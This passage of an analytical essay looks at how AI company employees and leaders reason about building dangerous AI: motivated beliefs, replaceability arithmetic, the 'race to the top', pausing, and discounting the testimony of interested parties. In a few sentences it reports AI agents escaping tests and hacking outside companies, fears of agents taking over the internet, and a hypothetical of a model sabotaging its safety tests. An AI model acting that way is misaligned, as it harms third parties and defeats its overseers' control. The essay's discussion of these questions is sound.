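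People at AI companies may keep building AI without deceiving themselves about its dangers. The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers at frontier companies off the record and described their motives to the podcast host Qureshi in June 2026. Some were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, and some thought it was coming whatever they did. Others wanted to secure their own future in case AI left most people in a "permanent underclass". The more powerful a researcher with that last fear expects AI to become, the more reason she has to want shares. She can see the danger clearly and keep building, as curious or career-minded physicists did at Los Alamos. Sun also met a few influential people who did not much mind whether humans stayed in charge.

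Most employees presumably want to think that they are doing more good than harm. Whether they are depends less on how dangerous AI is than on what difference their own company makes. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 12 per cent if her company keeps building. If she thinks it would be 11 per cent without the company, her company is adding a percentage point of risk and she ought to feel uneasy. If she can persuade herself that it would be 14 per cent, she can believe her company is removing two points. In both cases she will tell a journalist that the risk is 12 per cent, and she will sound frank. Nobody will ever observe what would have happened if her company had stopped, so nothing forces her to correct her estimate of the risk without it.

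Her wishes could affect that comparison by shaping how careful she believes her own company is. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Researchers at Anthropic at first took this as proof that their own approach was safer, according to Hindustan Times. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also attacked outside companies during tests. The researchers' first reaction may have been reasonable given what they knew, but it also flattered them. By contrast, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

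If staff at every company rated their own as the most careful, most of them would be wrong. Self-selection could also produce this pattern, because people who care about safety try to join the company they think is safest. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough.

Beliefs about timing can also be convenient. Someone can sincerely support a pause but always think the right moment is a little later, like the physicists who wanted to see the test first. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, said that company leaders had always promised to act when the machines crossed some threshold, and were now saying that "maybe that time is now". In September, the heads of four leading AI companies agreed that development should slow down, and two months later Anthropic sold its shares in a public listing. A listing does not contradict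 a slowdown, and the leaders may have changed their minds because of the summer's incidents. One would need to know what threshold each leader had stated beforehand to tell whether it had moved.

Employees have the most at stake in the belief that taking part helps. It lets an employee reconcile her fear of the technology with being paid to build it. She can hold it at almost any estimate of the danger, since a greater danger makes it seem more important to have careful people involved. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. He is also unsure whether he would have done more good by staying to work on safety, so he evidently does not think it foolish to believe that taking part helps.

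Social pressure can affect all of these judgements. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" had become one of the lowest-status labels in Silicon Valley and that the label discouraged young people from working on safety, though it affected technical safety research less. By September, so many colleagues were speaking up that some employees may have found it harder to sound calm than worried.

### How developers rank the risks of their own products

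Most decisions about risk inside a company are much smaller than the decision whether to stop building. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions with little supervision. The researchers picked five risks at random from those each developer considered relevant to the product, and the developer ranked them and explained the order.

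Developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen mentioned how well the agent did its task, 13 whether customers would use it, 12 failures after release and 11 the risk of breaking regulations. They paid less attention to wider harms such as lost jobs. One developer put off addressing the risk that the agent might exploit users' trust, saying it was "much longer along the road map".

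Reducing a risk often meant making the agent less useful, for example by limiting the tools it could use. Twenty-two developers said safeguards increased engineering costs, 12 said they reduced performance, and nine said there was too little time. Fifteen described risks as partly someone else's responsibility. One called himself "the tech guy" and said regulatory worries were not really his concern.

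These answers show what developers chose to work on, which may differ from what they believed. A developer can think that AI will destroy many jobs and still spend the week fixing a bug because that is her job. Some developers also gave a risk *higher* priority when nobody fully understood how to prevent it, which is evidence against the idea that they avoided unpleasant facts. Their confidence is a better place to look for distortion. Fourteen developers considered how robust their system was, and those who trusted it tended to give the related risks lower priority. They may have been right to trust it, but if they did so partly because they wanted to release it, a product goal would have changed a belief about safety.

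IBM is not a frontier AI company, and Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on reducing risks. Three of the people who classified the answers were IBM employees at the time, though they discussed their categories with co-authors from outside IBM. The study was not designed to measure distortion, and the testimony from Anthropic and OpenAI cannot measure it either.

### What the companies say

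Anthropic's leaders argue that commercial success serves safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to start a "race to the top" by showing that careful development can succeed, so that other companies have to compete on safety. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company presented even its listing as a step towards reducing the dangers. On this account, employees' interest in a higher share price is usually compatible with wanting the world to be safe.

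OpenAI's top policy executive, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that the company would "slow or stop" systems that it could not properly safeguard. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for safety rules enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Lehane's promise depends on OpenAI's own judgement of whether its safeguards are good enough, and a convenient belief could do the most damage there. Pachocki's proposal would take some of that judgement away from people who hold shares. Coxon said that all the leading companies only paid lip service to slowing down, so that their employees would not leave.

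Anthropic's leaders seem to take the effect of money seriously. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members are meant to be "financially disinterested" can elect a majority of the board, while a company organised by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, repeated a report that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about whether the company can keep people who are committed to its mission when the incentives are so large. Interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero.

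According to one candidate's online account, he answered honestly that he would not be happy. The question may put off people who care only about money, but candidates benefit from giving the right answer whether or not they mean it. It also concerns shares the candidate does not yet own. Someone who would calmly accept the loss when interviewed may feel differently three years later, with a mortgage, a charitable pledge and $10 million in unvested shares.

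The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company tried to sound like a normal business by playing down in its prospectus both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The same people have to reassure investors and frighten regulators, and they may adjust their words to each audience without changing what they believe. But the experiments on debaters and people preparing for an interview suggest that those who write the reassuring version may come to believe more of it.

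## Are the reasons given for building a dangerous technology sound or merely convenient?

People who build a technology that they think is dangerous usually give one or more of five reasons:

- someone else would build it anyway;
- a careful builder is better than a careless one;
- a leading company can raise the standards of the others;
- people have more influence from inside;
- the benefits outweigh the risk.

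Any of these reasons can be correct, but they all support the conclusion that someone who already wants the job would like to reach. Suppose a frontier AI company offers a job to the engineer from the earlier sections, who thinks the company's work is dangerous. To judge her reasons for accepting, she has to know what assumptions each one depends on and what would show it was wrong.

### Someone else would build it anyway

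Andrew Fastow was finance chief of Enron, an American company that went bankrupt in 2001, and went to prison after helping to conceal its losses. He later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", but admitted that this did not excuse what he did (quoted in Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*).

Fastow's argument assumes that somebody else would take the job and do it in much the same way. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. The person who would otherwise have had her job would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week.

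The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose the job at the AI company does 100 units of harm and 60 of good. If the engineer declines, there is a 90 per cent chance that an equally able engineer takes it and a 10 per cent chance that nobody does. On average, 90 units of harm and 54 of good would then happen without her, so by accepting she adds only a tenth of each. If r is the chance that an equal takes her place, the net difference she makes is:

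(1 − r) × (good − harm)

| How she counts | Harm she adds | Good she adds | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring replacement | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Allowing for replacement on both sides | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Allowing for replacement on the harm only | 10 | 60 | +50 |

If an equal replacement would take the job, she makes less of a difference, but that cannot turn a harmful job into a good one. The job looks good in the last row only because she assumes that someone else would do the harm if she didn't, but nobody else would do the good. Making this assumption without a reason is a sign of rationalisation.

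The reasons people give are sometimes sound. MacAskill argued that a person who takes a high-paying job and gives away most of her pay can count nearly all of her donations as good she has done, because whoever else got the job would probably have kept the money. His argument doesn't extend to the good that the job itself does.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once promoted the replacement argument, that someone else would do the job anyway, and used it as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for presenting the argument too simply. It pointed out that employers often cannot find a suitable substitute, and that half of a large harm is still large. It added that, under most moral theories that don't judge acts only by their results, the difference a worker makes is not the only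 thing that counts against her. For example, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

The engineer can check the 90 per cent figure by asking how long the job has been vacant and what the company would do if she declined. If the company has been looking for a year, the figure is too high. But she may not want to ask, because the argument lets her take the job without having to believe that the technology is safe.

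Falk and colleagues tested how people behave when they think their own refusal may not matter. They offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the killing of a healthy mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, without seeing each other's choices, and if even one person took the money, eight mice died. Forty-six per cent took the money when deciding alone, compared with 59 per cent in groups, and every group's mice died. (The laboratory would have killed all the mice anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

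People who thought their choice was unlikely to matter took the money more often. They estimated how likely it was to matter after choosing, so some of the estimates may have been excuses. In a second experiment, about donating to a charity for children with cancer, spectators with nothing to gain gave very similar estimates, which suggests that excuses did not distort the estimates much.

Participants overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome. The median person in a group thought there was about a 10 per cent chance that the other seven would all refuse. Because 59 per cent took the money, the actual chance was about 0.2 per cent (0.41⁷). The excuse that refusing alone would not save the mice was therefore true for almost everyone who used it, but the mice would have lived if everyone had refused.

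*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) found that people used the excuse that someone else would do it anyway only when there was no social norm against the selfish choice. This finding is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which people let mice be killed for money, since most people think needless killing is wrong. If the finding holds more widely, the excuse should be common in AI, where people disagree about whether building the most powerful systems is wrong.

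### A careful builder is better than a careless one

In 2016 Boris Johnson, then British foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place, with "nothing like the same compunctions". Anthropic makes a similar argument about AI. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its work "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

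This argument can succeed where simple replacement fails, because it assumes that the two builders differ. Suppose the engineer would do 90 units of harm and 66 of good, while anyone else who might take the job would do 100 and 60. If someone else is 90 per cent likely to take the job when she declines, then by accepting it she adds, on average, no harm and 12 units of good. If the chance is only 50 per cent, she adds 40 units of harm and 36 of good, and she should decline. At 60 per cent, the added harm and good are equal.

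However, the company probably wants her because she is good at building AI. If she is 10 per cent more productive at everything, she does 110 units of harm and 66 of good. With a 90 per cent chance of replacement, she then adds 20 units of harm and only 12 of good. In his examples, MacAskill assumed that a charity's second choice would be slightly less effective, but he saw no reason to think that an altruist at a petrochemical company would cause more carbon emissions than her replacement. If that company also hires the best applicant, its second choice might produce less oil. MacAskill suggested that an altruist might use her position to reduce emissions, but she could do so only if the job gave her some discretion.

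The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is harder to make for a company than for an engineer. Someone else may fill a job that an engineer declines, but a careful new company usually adds to the careless ones rather than replacing them. Suppose two companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the chance of at least one doing so is 9.8 per cent. If a third company joins them with a chance of only 2 per cent, the total rises to 11.6 per cent. To make up for its own risk, the newcomer would have to reduce each rival's risk to about 4 per cent, by taking their business, slowing them down or making them safer.

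Even safety work might do harm. *AI Safety* (2024) compares it to giving chalk to a climber. If the climber is going to fall eventually, a better grip lets him climb higher before he does. Likewise, if an AI system is going to fail eventually, safety work that delays the failure makes the system more powerful when it first fails. The comparison doesn't hold if safety work can prevent the failure altogether, or if people use the extra time to prepare for it, so someone who defends building AI carefully needs grounds for expecting one of these.

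The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that such calculations could leave out a person's deepest commitments. In an example that MacAskill discusses, George is a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered work at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, someone more zealous will take the job. Williams argued that George still has a strong reason to refuse, because the job would violate his deepest commitments.

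The comparison with rivals sets a low standard for someone who wants the job. She only has to be more careful than a rival she may never have met, even if that isn't careful enough. A record of taking the same shortcuts as her rivals whenever they were about to overtake her would be evidence against her claim to be more careful.

### A leading company can raise the standards of the others

A careful company might make up for the risk it adds by making its rivals safer. Anthropic's "race to the top" depends on this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that they copy its responsible practices because those practices attract good staff.

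His evidence comes from recruiting. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from the person with the most reason to believe it, and he gives no count of successes and failures. Becoming interested in a practice is also different from adopting it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice to please the company, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters to recruits.

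A better test would be to list the practices Anthropic adopted first, with dates, and check whether rivals adopted them sooner than they would have otherwise. The clearest recent case is Anthropic's promise in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI soon made a similar promise, though thezvi thinks neither company has provided all the access it promised.

The test also has to include any harm that leading causes. Amodei concedes that a company has more power to raise standards when it is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If a company makes its rivals a fifth safer but also speeds them up by a year, it may have done no good, since everyone has less time to prepare. Amodei adds that the race to the top also works to some extent for a company that is behind, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

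Employees who believe this argument can treat commercial success as a contribution to safety. Following the argument when it requires no sacrifice is therefore weak evidence that they are sincere, because a company that cared only about money would also want to lead. Decisions that require sacrifice are better evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue, or much of its lead, at many points. thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

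### People have more influence from inside

In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh (2026) uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms to describe the employee's choice between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (staying to argue for change). If she leaves, she gives up her access but can speak freely.

The argument works only if the good she does through her influence exceeds the harm she does through her work. In the replacement example, where an equal was ready to take her place, the job left a shortfall of 4 units. Suppose she has a 20 per cent chance of taking part in an important safety decision and, if she does, a 10 per cent chance of changing it. That gives her a 2 per cent chance of making a difference, so the better decision would have to be worth at least 200 units to make up the shortfall. A decision about launching a dangerous model could easily be worth that much.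 But if she is a junior engineer with a 0.01 per cent chance of making a difference, the better decision would have to be worth at least 40,000 units.

She also has to subtract the influence she would have had outside the company. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with helping to make safety concerns mainstream. Few newcomers could have achieved as much by arguing in company meetings. But journalists took him seriously because he had worked there.

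Employees can easily keep putting off using their influence. An employee who objects to every launch may lose her colleagues' trust, so she has a reason to keep quiet about this launch and speak up about the next, when the stakes will be higher, but she will have the same reason to keep quiet then. Meanwhile, she may come to share her colleagues' values, as MacAskill warned about lucrative careers in general. If after several years she can't name a decision she changed, she has good evidence that the argument about having influence doesn't apply to her.

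### The benefits outweigh the risk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argued that "not building the technology deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

If the choice is between building AI now and never building it, large benefits could justify a considerable risk. But people could also build it later and more safely. A year's delay is worthwhile if:

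reduction in the chance of catastrophe × loss in a catastrophe > benefits lost by waiting

Suppose AI would save 20 million lives a year, and an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. A one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points (20 million divided by 8 billion). This calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and benefits other than saving lives, which would weaken it.

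The size of the benefits doesn't settle how fast to build AI. Amodei seems to agree, since he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A critic can accept that AI will cure diseases and still refute the case for building at full speed by showing that waiting would reduce the risk enough to justify the delay.

A person who wants the job can easily picture the patients she might save, but waiting saves no one she can picture as easily. She can also count benefits to strangers without asking whether they would accept the risk. She probably benefits more than they do, because she is paid whether or not the cures arrive.

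### Every company thinks its rivals are worse

Companies in a race often combine several of these arguments, saying that the technology is coming anyway and their rivals are less careful, so they should stay ahead. If five companies each claim to be the most careful, at most one can be right, so someone who knows nothing else about them should give each claim at most a one in five chance of being true.

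Four of the five companies could truthfully make the weaker claim that at least one rival is more careless, but that claim supports much less. The second most careless company could make it, and the world would still be safer if that company closed, unless the most careless one took all its business.

Employees who believe their company is more careful than its rivals could be honestly mistaken, because they see its precautions every day but hear about rivals mostly when something goes wrong. Outsiders may see the company differently. According to Nolan, some prominent people in AI safety who were once Anthropic's allies now regard it as a threat. An employee can test her argument by imagining that a rival's employee made it about the rival company. If she would want more evidence before accepting it, she should want the same evidence for her own version.

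Governments make the same argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Trump administration official: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes described Amodei's proposal to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

### Would slowing down alone change anything?

People who defend staying in the race can admit they may be wrong about their rivals and still argue that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a game where each does better by competing, whatever the others do, even though all would do better by cooperating.

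How much a company can achieve by pausing alone depends on its lead. If its closest rival is three months behind and keeps going, a year's pause delays the most advanced AI by about three months. If the two are level, the pause causes no delay. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress. If so, an agreement between just those two could achieve much more than either could alone.

A leader that pauses also stops showing its rivals what is possible, and may make it easier for them to slow down too. In the charity experiment by Falk and colleagues, some people made their choices one after another, and hardly anyone donated after learning that someone had already chosen the money. Companies may react to a rival's launch in the same way, though the experiment does not show that one company's restraint would spread as easily.

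Many insiders have concluded that companies should slow down together. In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI, and OpenAI said that no single company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, employees of several companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI progress (Fortune, 2026).

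Amodei's September essay is the fullest argument for this from the head of a frontier company. He gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

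1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Umoh points out that the limits on speed depend on other companies. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. That is a sensible answer to a race in which one company slowing down by itself achieves little, but a company would also propose it if it wanted to seem willing to slow down without losing anything. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that, in his view, a slowdown must not let China overtake America and its allies. If others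 will never meet his conditions, he can keep supporting a slowdown that never happens.

The essay also explains why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so he asked what anyone would do with the extra time. This is a reasonable point about research, but he now also wants time for the public to decide how to use AI, and that reason applied in 2023 too.

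thezvi suggests a question that would help to show whether the race is Amodei's real objection to a pause: would he support one that included everyone? Someone who keeps building only because rivals would carry on should say yes. In his November essay Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and cites the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, as well as the danger from authoritarian states. So the race may not be his only reason, and an agreement with China might not change his mind.

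### What would change the builder's mind?

A convenient argument can still be correct. Joseph Rotblat justified working on the atomic bomb by the threat of a German one. This reason suited a physicist who wanted to do the research, but he could say that it depended on the German threat, and he left the project when that threat had gone.

Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". The promise doesn't specify what evidence would lead the company to believe this. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. The promise would be much easier to check if Anthropic committed to stopping if, for example, a model sabotaged its own safety tests twice and nobody could explain why within three months.

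Before she accepts the job, the engineer can likewise decide what would make her leave. She might leave if the company has trouble replacing people like her, if it drops a safety test because a rival has launched, or if two years pass without her changing any of its decisions. She should choose events that could really happen and that other people could recognise. Otherwise she can pick a condition that will never be met, or redefine it when it is, as NASA did with its cracked turbine blades.

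If she can't name such an event, her argument may still be right, but her confidence tells other people little, because she might have been just as confident whatever had happened. Someone who thinks nobody should work at a frontier AI company should likewise be able to say what would persuade him that insiders had made AI safer, such as their stopping a dangerous launch that no rival then carried out.

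## When is it fair to discount a claim because of who makes it?

An engineer argues that her shutdown system will work in Norway because a heater keeps the relay above freezing. A critic dismisses her argument because she owns shares in the company. Her shares don't affect whether the heater keeps the relay warm. The critic has committed an ad hominem fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of a fault in the person who makes it. Textbooks call it a circumstantial ad hominem when the supposed fault is a selfish motive or a bias, according to *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*.

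Now suppose she says only that she has seen confidential test results and that the product is safe. The critic cannot examine the results, so he has to decide how far to trust her, and her shares are a good reason to trust her less. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, explains that a conflict of interest weakens the support a person's word gives to a claim, but doesn't make the claim false. When someone offers an argument, other people can check her reasons for themselves, so they depend less on her word. Cook (2011), in *Bad logic, but good statistics*, says that judging a claim by its source is a reasonable starting point, but that people should revise that judgement when they get data.

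Most arguments about risk also contain some testimony. In Aikin's example, young people carrying book bags on a university campus are probably students, but that inference is much weaker if they are also wearing visitors' badges. Similarly, the engineer could describe her heater accurately but leave out a test it failed. The critic can fairly cite her shares as a reason to ask for all the tests. If he gets them and finds nothing wrong, he can't then cite her shares as a reason to reject her conclusion.

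### How much is an interested person's word worth?

Bayes' rule shows how much to discount someone's word. Hearing an insider say "safe" multiplies the odds that the product is safe by this ratio:

chance that she says "safe" if it is safe ÷ chance that she says "safe" if it is dangerous

Suppose she says a product is safe 95 per cent of the time when it is safe and 60 per cent of the time when it is dangerous, and otherwise warns that it is dangerous. Her reassurance multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Her warning multiplies the odds of danger by 0.40/0.05, or 8. The warning is much stronger evidence because she would rarely give it about a safe product.

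Warnings might become good for business, or for her standing among her friends. If she then warns people about 20 per cent of safe products, and still about 40 per cent of dangerous ones, her warning only doubles the odds of danger. The table shows how an outsider who put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should respond:

| What the insider says | Odds of danger multiplied by | Outsider's new estimate |
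|---|---|---|
| "Safe", when warnings bring no reward | 0.63 | 6.6% |
| A warning, when warnings bring no reward | 8 | 47% |
| "Safe", when warnings bring a reward | 0.75 | 7.7% |
| A warning, when warnings bring a reward | 2 | 18% |

These numbers are invented, and the results depend on them. If the reward also led her to warn about more of the dangerous products, say 60 per cent instead of 40, her warning would triple the odds that a product is dangerous.

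In all these cases, a biased insider's reassurance is still weak evidence that a product is safe. It would be evidence of danger only if she were more likely to call a product safe when it was dangerous than when it was safe. An outsider who knows nothing about the products and calls half of them safe at random provides no evidence either way. Ball (2026) claims in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators. That is true only if their bias harms their judgement more than their access to the evidence improves it.

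Bias also limits how much an insider's reassurance can raise the odds that a product is safe, however good she says her evidence is. If she calls 60 per cent of dangerous products safe, her word can multiply those odds by at most 1/0.60, or about 1.7, even if she recognises every safe product. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) found the same levelling off in a similar model. Increasingly strong evidence can bring people close to certainty only if its source is fully reliable.

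Asking more insiders may not help much. If ten of them reached their views independently, their reassurances would multiply the odds of safety by about 100 (1.58¹⁰). But if they own the same shares and have read the same summary, the tenth reassurance adds very little. The same is true of ten campaigners who share a funder and a circle of friends.

People seem to adjust for the source of a claim in roughly the right way when they have no side to defend. Hahn and colleagues showed 97 school students in South Wales short dialogues and asked how convinced the listener should be. In one, a man says that a drug is safe because he has read that it had no side effects in testing. The dialogue varied the number of experiments (one or fifty) and where he read about them (the journal *Science* or a circular email). Students found the argument more convincing with fifty experiments and with *Science*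 as the source, and the two together increased conviction by more than the sum of their separate effects. *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) also found that people's judgements of personal attacks depended on the factors that matter in Bayes' rule.

People may be worse at judging whether a personal attack is relevant when they care who wins the argument. Aikin thinks they are likely to overrate the relevance of attacks on opponents and underrate the relevance of attacks on allies. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that unconscious bias can make an attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

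### What do people who warn stand to gain?

People who warn about a technology have interests too. A safety researcher's salary and a campaigner's donations depend partly on others believing the risk is high. Funders have reputations to protect, and someone who has warned about AI for 20 years could lose status, friends and much of her sense of who she is if it proved harmless. Suppose a campaigner warns about 95 per cent of dangerous products and 60 per cent of safe ones, and calls the rest safe. Her warning multiplies the odds that a product is dangerous by only about 1.6, but her statement that a product is safe multiplies the odds that it is safe by 8.

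Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that advanced AI would kill everyone. In an online discussion of their book, someone accused the founders of an AI start-up of motivated reasoning. A commenter replied that the institute paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that both would probably lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was very low. The commenter was showing how easily people could make the same accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares, not claiming that money had shaped the two men's views.

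Others in the discussion thought the two sides' incentives were far from equal. One said that a safety researcher at OpenAI could start on $310,000 to $460,000 plus shares, so Yudkowsky and Soares were not earning much by the industry's standards. The founder of a successful AI start-up, by contrast, could become a billionaire, the same person said. Someone objected that this argument applied only to people AI companies would hire. For others, a job warning about AI might pay much better than similar work on malaria or farm animals.

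Yudkowsky wrote that he had received a separate gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He added that he had already changed the institute's mission twice, first after realising in 2001 that powerful AI might not be safe by default. One of the start-up's founders said that he too had formed his views before he could profit from them, and had argued publicly against fears about AI before he planned to start a company. If both accounts are right, money did not create either man's opinion, but it could still make that opinion harder to give up.

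Some people, including Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, have given up or risked money to warn about AI. This suggests that they are sincere, but sincere people can still be wrong. Warning about AI can also bring rewards other than money. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, though it says these do not invalidate the warnings. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that insiders may be flattered by the idea that their own genius has made AI dangerous.

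People who warn about AI may also have motives to believe it is safe. Many of them are enthusiastic about technology and hope that AI will cure diseases and save people they love, so they would like to find a good argument that it is safe to build.

### Are warnings a form of advertising?

Some critics argue that AI companies and their staff help to sell AI when they warn about its dangers. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that investors need to believe they are paying for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and that warnings of extinction make AI sound powerful. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) describes the warnings as "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

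Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and Jacobin accepts that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger believe what they say. But a warning can help sales without being any less accurate. If insiders would warn about the same products whether or not it helped sales, their warnings are equally good evidence. The sales benefit weakens that evidence only if it leads insiders to raise more false alarms or to believe in dangers that don't exist.

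AI companies have raised at least one alarm that looks false in hindsight. In 2019, OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model because it thought releasing it was too dangerous. When the company later released it, the only result was more curiosity about its work, according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing", but that his company soon restricted a security tool of its own. OpenAI may have copied the marketing or found the same danger.

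The warning about Mythos also described a skill that customers might pay for. They would find it less attractive to hear that a company's product could escape its control and kill everyone. In March 2026, 57 per cent of respondents to an NBC poll said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Fast Company doubts that frightening people is a good way to build a brand. Big Technology argues that employees' warnings could lead to pauses just when the companies need to grow, and that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure".

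However, a warning that puts off the public might still impress investors. Anthropic's record listing came two months after Coxon and Hubinger's warnings. The warnings evidently did not scare investors away, though they may not have attracted them either.

Prasad suggests in *Is there a '10%' chance AI kills us all* that AI companies could use fear to "regulate [their] competitors out of existence". Whether they could depends on the rules. An expensive licence would burden a small company more than a large one, but a ban on training more powerful models would hurt the leaders most. If insiders' warnings were meant to keep competitors out, we would expect those insiders to support the licence and oppose the ban. Some AI company employees have called for a pause in development, which counts against this motive in their case. Dario Amodei's opposition to a full pause fits the motive better,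 though he could also oppose one for the reasons he gives.

### Why were specialists more worried than expert forecasters?

A forecasting tournament shows how hard it is to explain a disagreement by one side's motives. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Hadshar counts 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-term threat from AI. The two groups discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

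In an online discussion of the results, one commenter proposed that AI safety workers gain money and status by exaggerating the danger, and that people who overestimate the danger are more likely to become AI safety specialists. A second replied that AI developers gain money and status by playing the danger down, and that the first commenter's argument would apply equally to nuclear war or climate change. The second commenter accepted that motivated reasoning might play some part, but wanted further evidence.

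The objection shows that anyone can invent a motive for either side, so we cannot tell which side is wrong from the existence of a motive. The specialists may still have been biased. Others in the discussion also questioned the original accusation's premise that the AI specialists were mostly safety workers.

Another commenter offered two explanations that did not depend on money. About 42 per cent of the specialists had attended meetings of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The organisers had also shown participants earlier estimates of the risk from AI, mostly around 5 per cent, and the specialists might have stayed closer to them. The wording of such questions can affect the answers. When researchers asked the public about extinction, the typical answer was 5 per cent with one wording and 1 in 15 million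 with another.

As with the toxicologists, a more specific accusation would be easier to test. If specialists exaggerate the dangers they are paid to study, those who work on engineered pathogens should give unusually high risk estimates for pathogens but not for AI, and AI specialists should do the reverse. Specialists might also give higher estimates for their own subject because they know more about it, so this pattern would not prove bias. Its absence, however, would count against the accusation.

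### Making an accusation of bias useful

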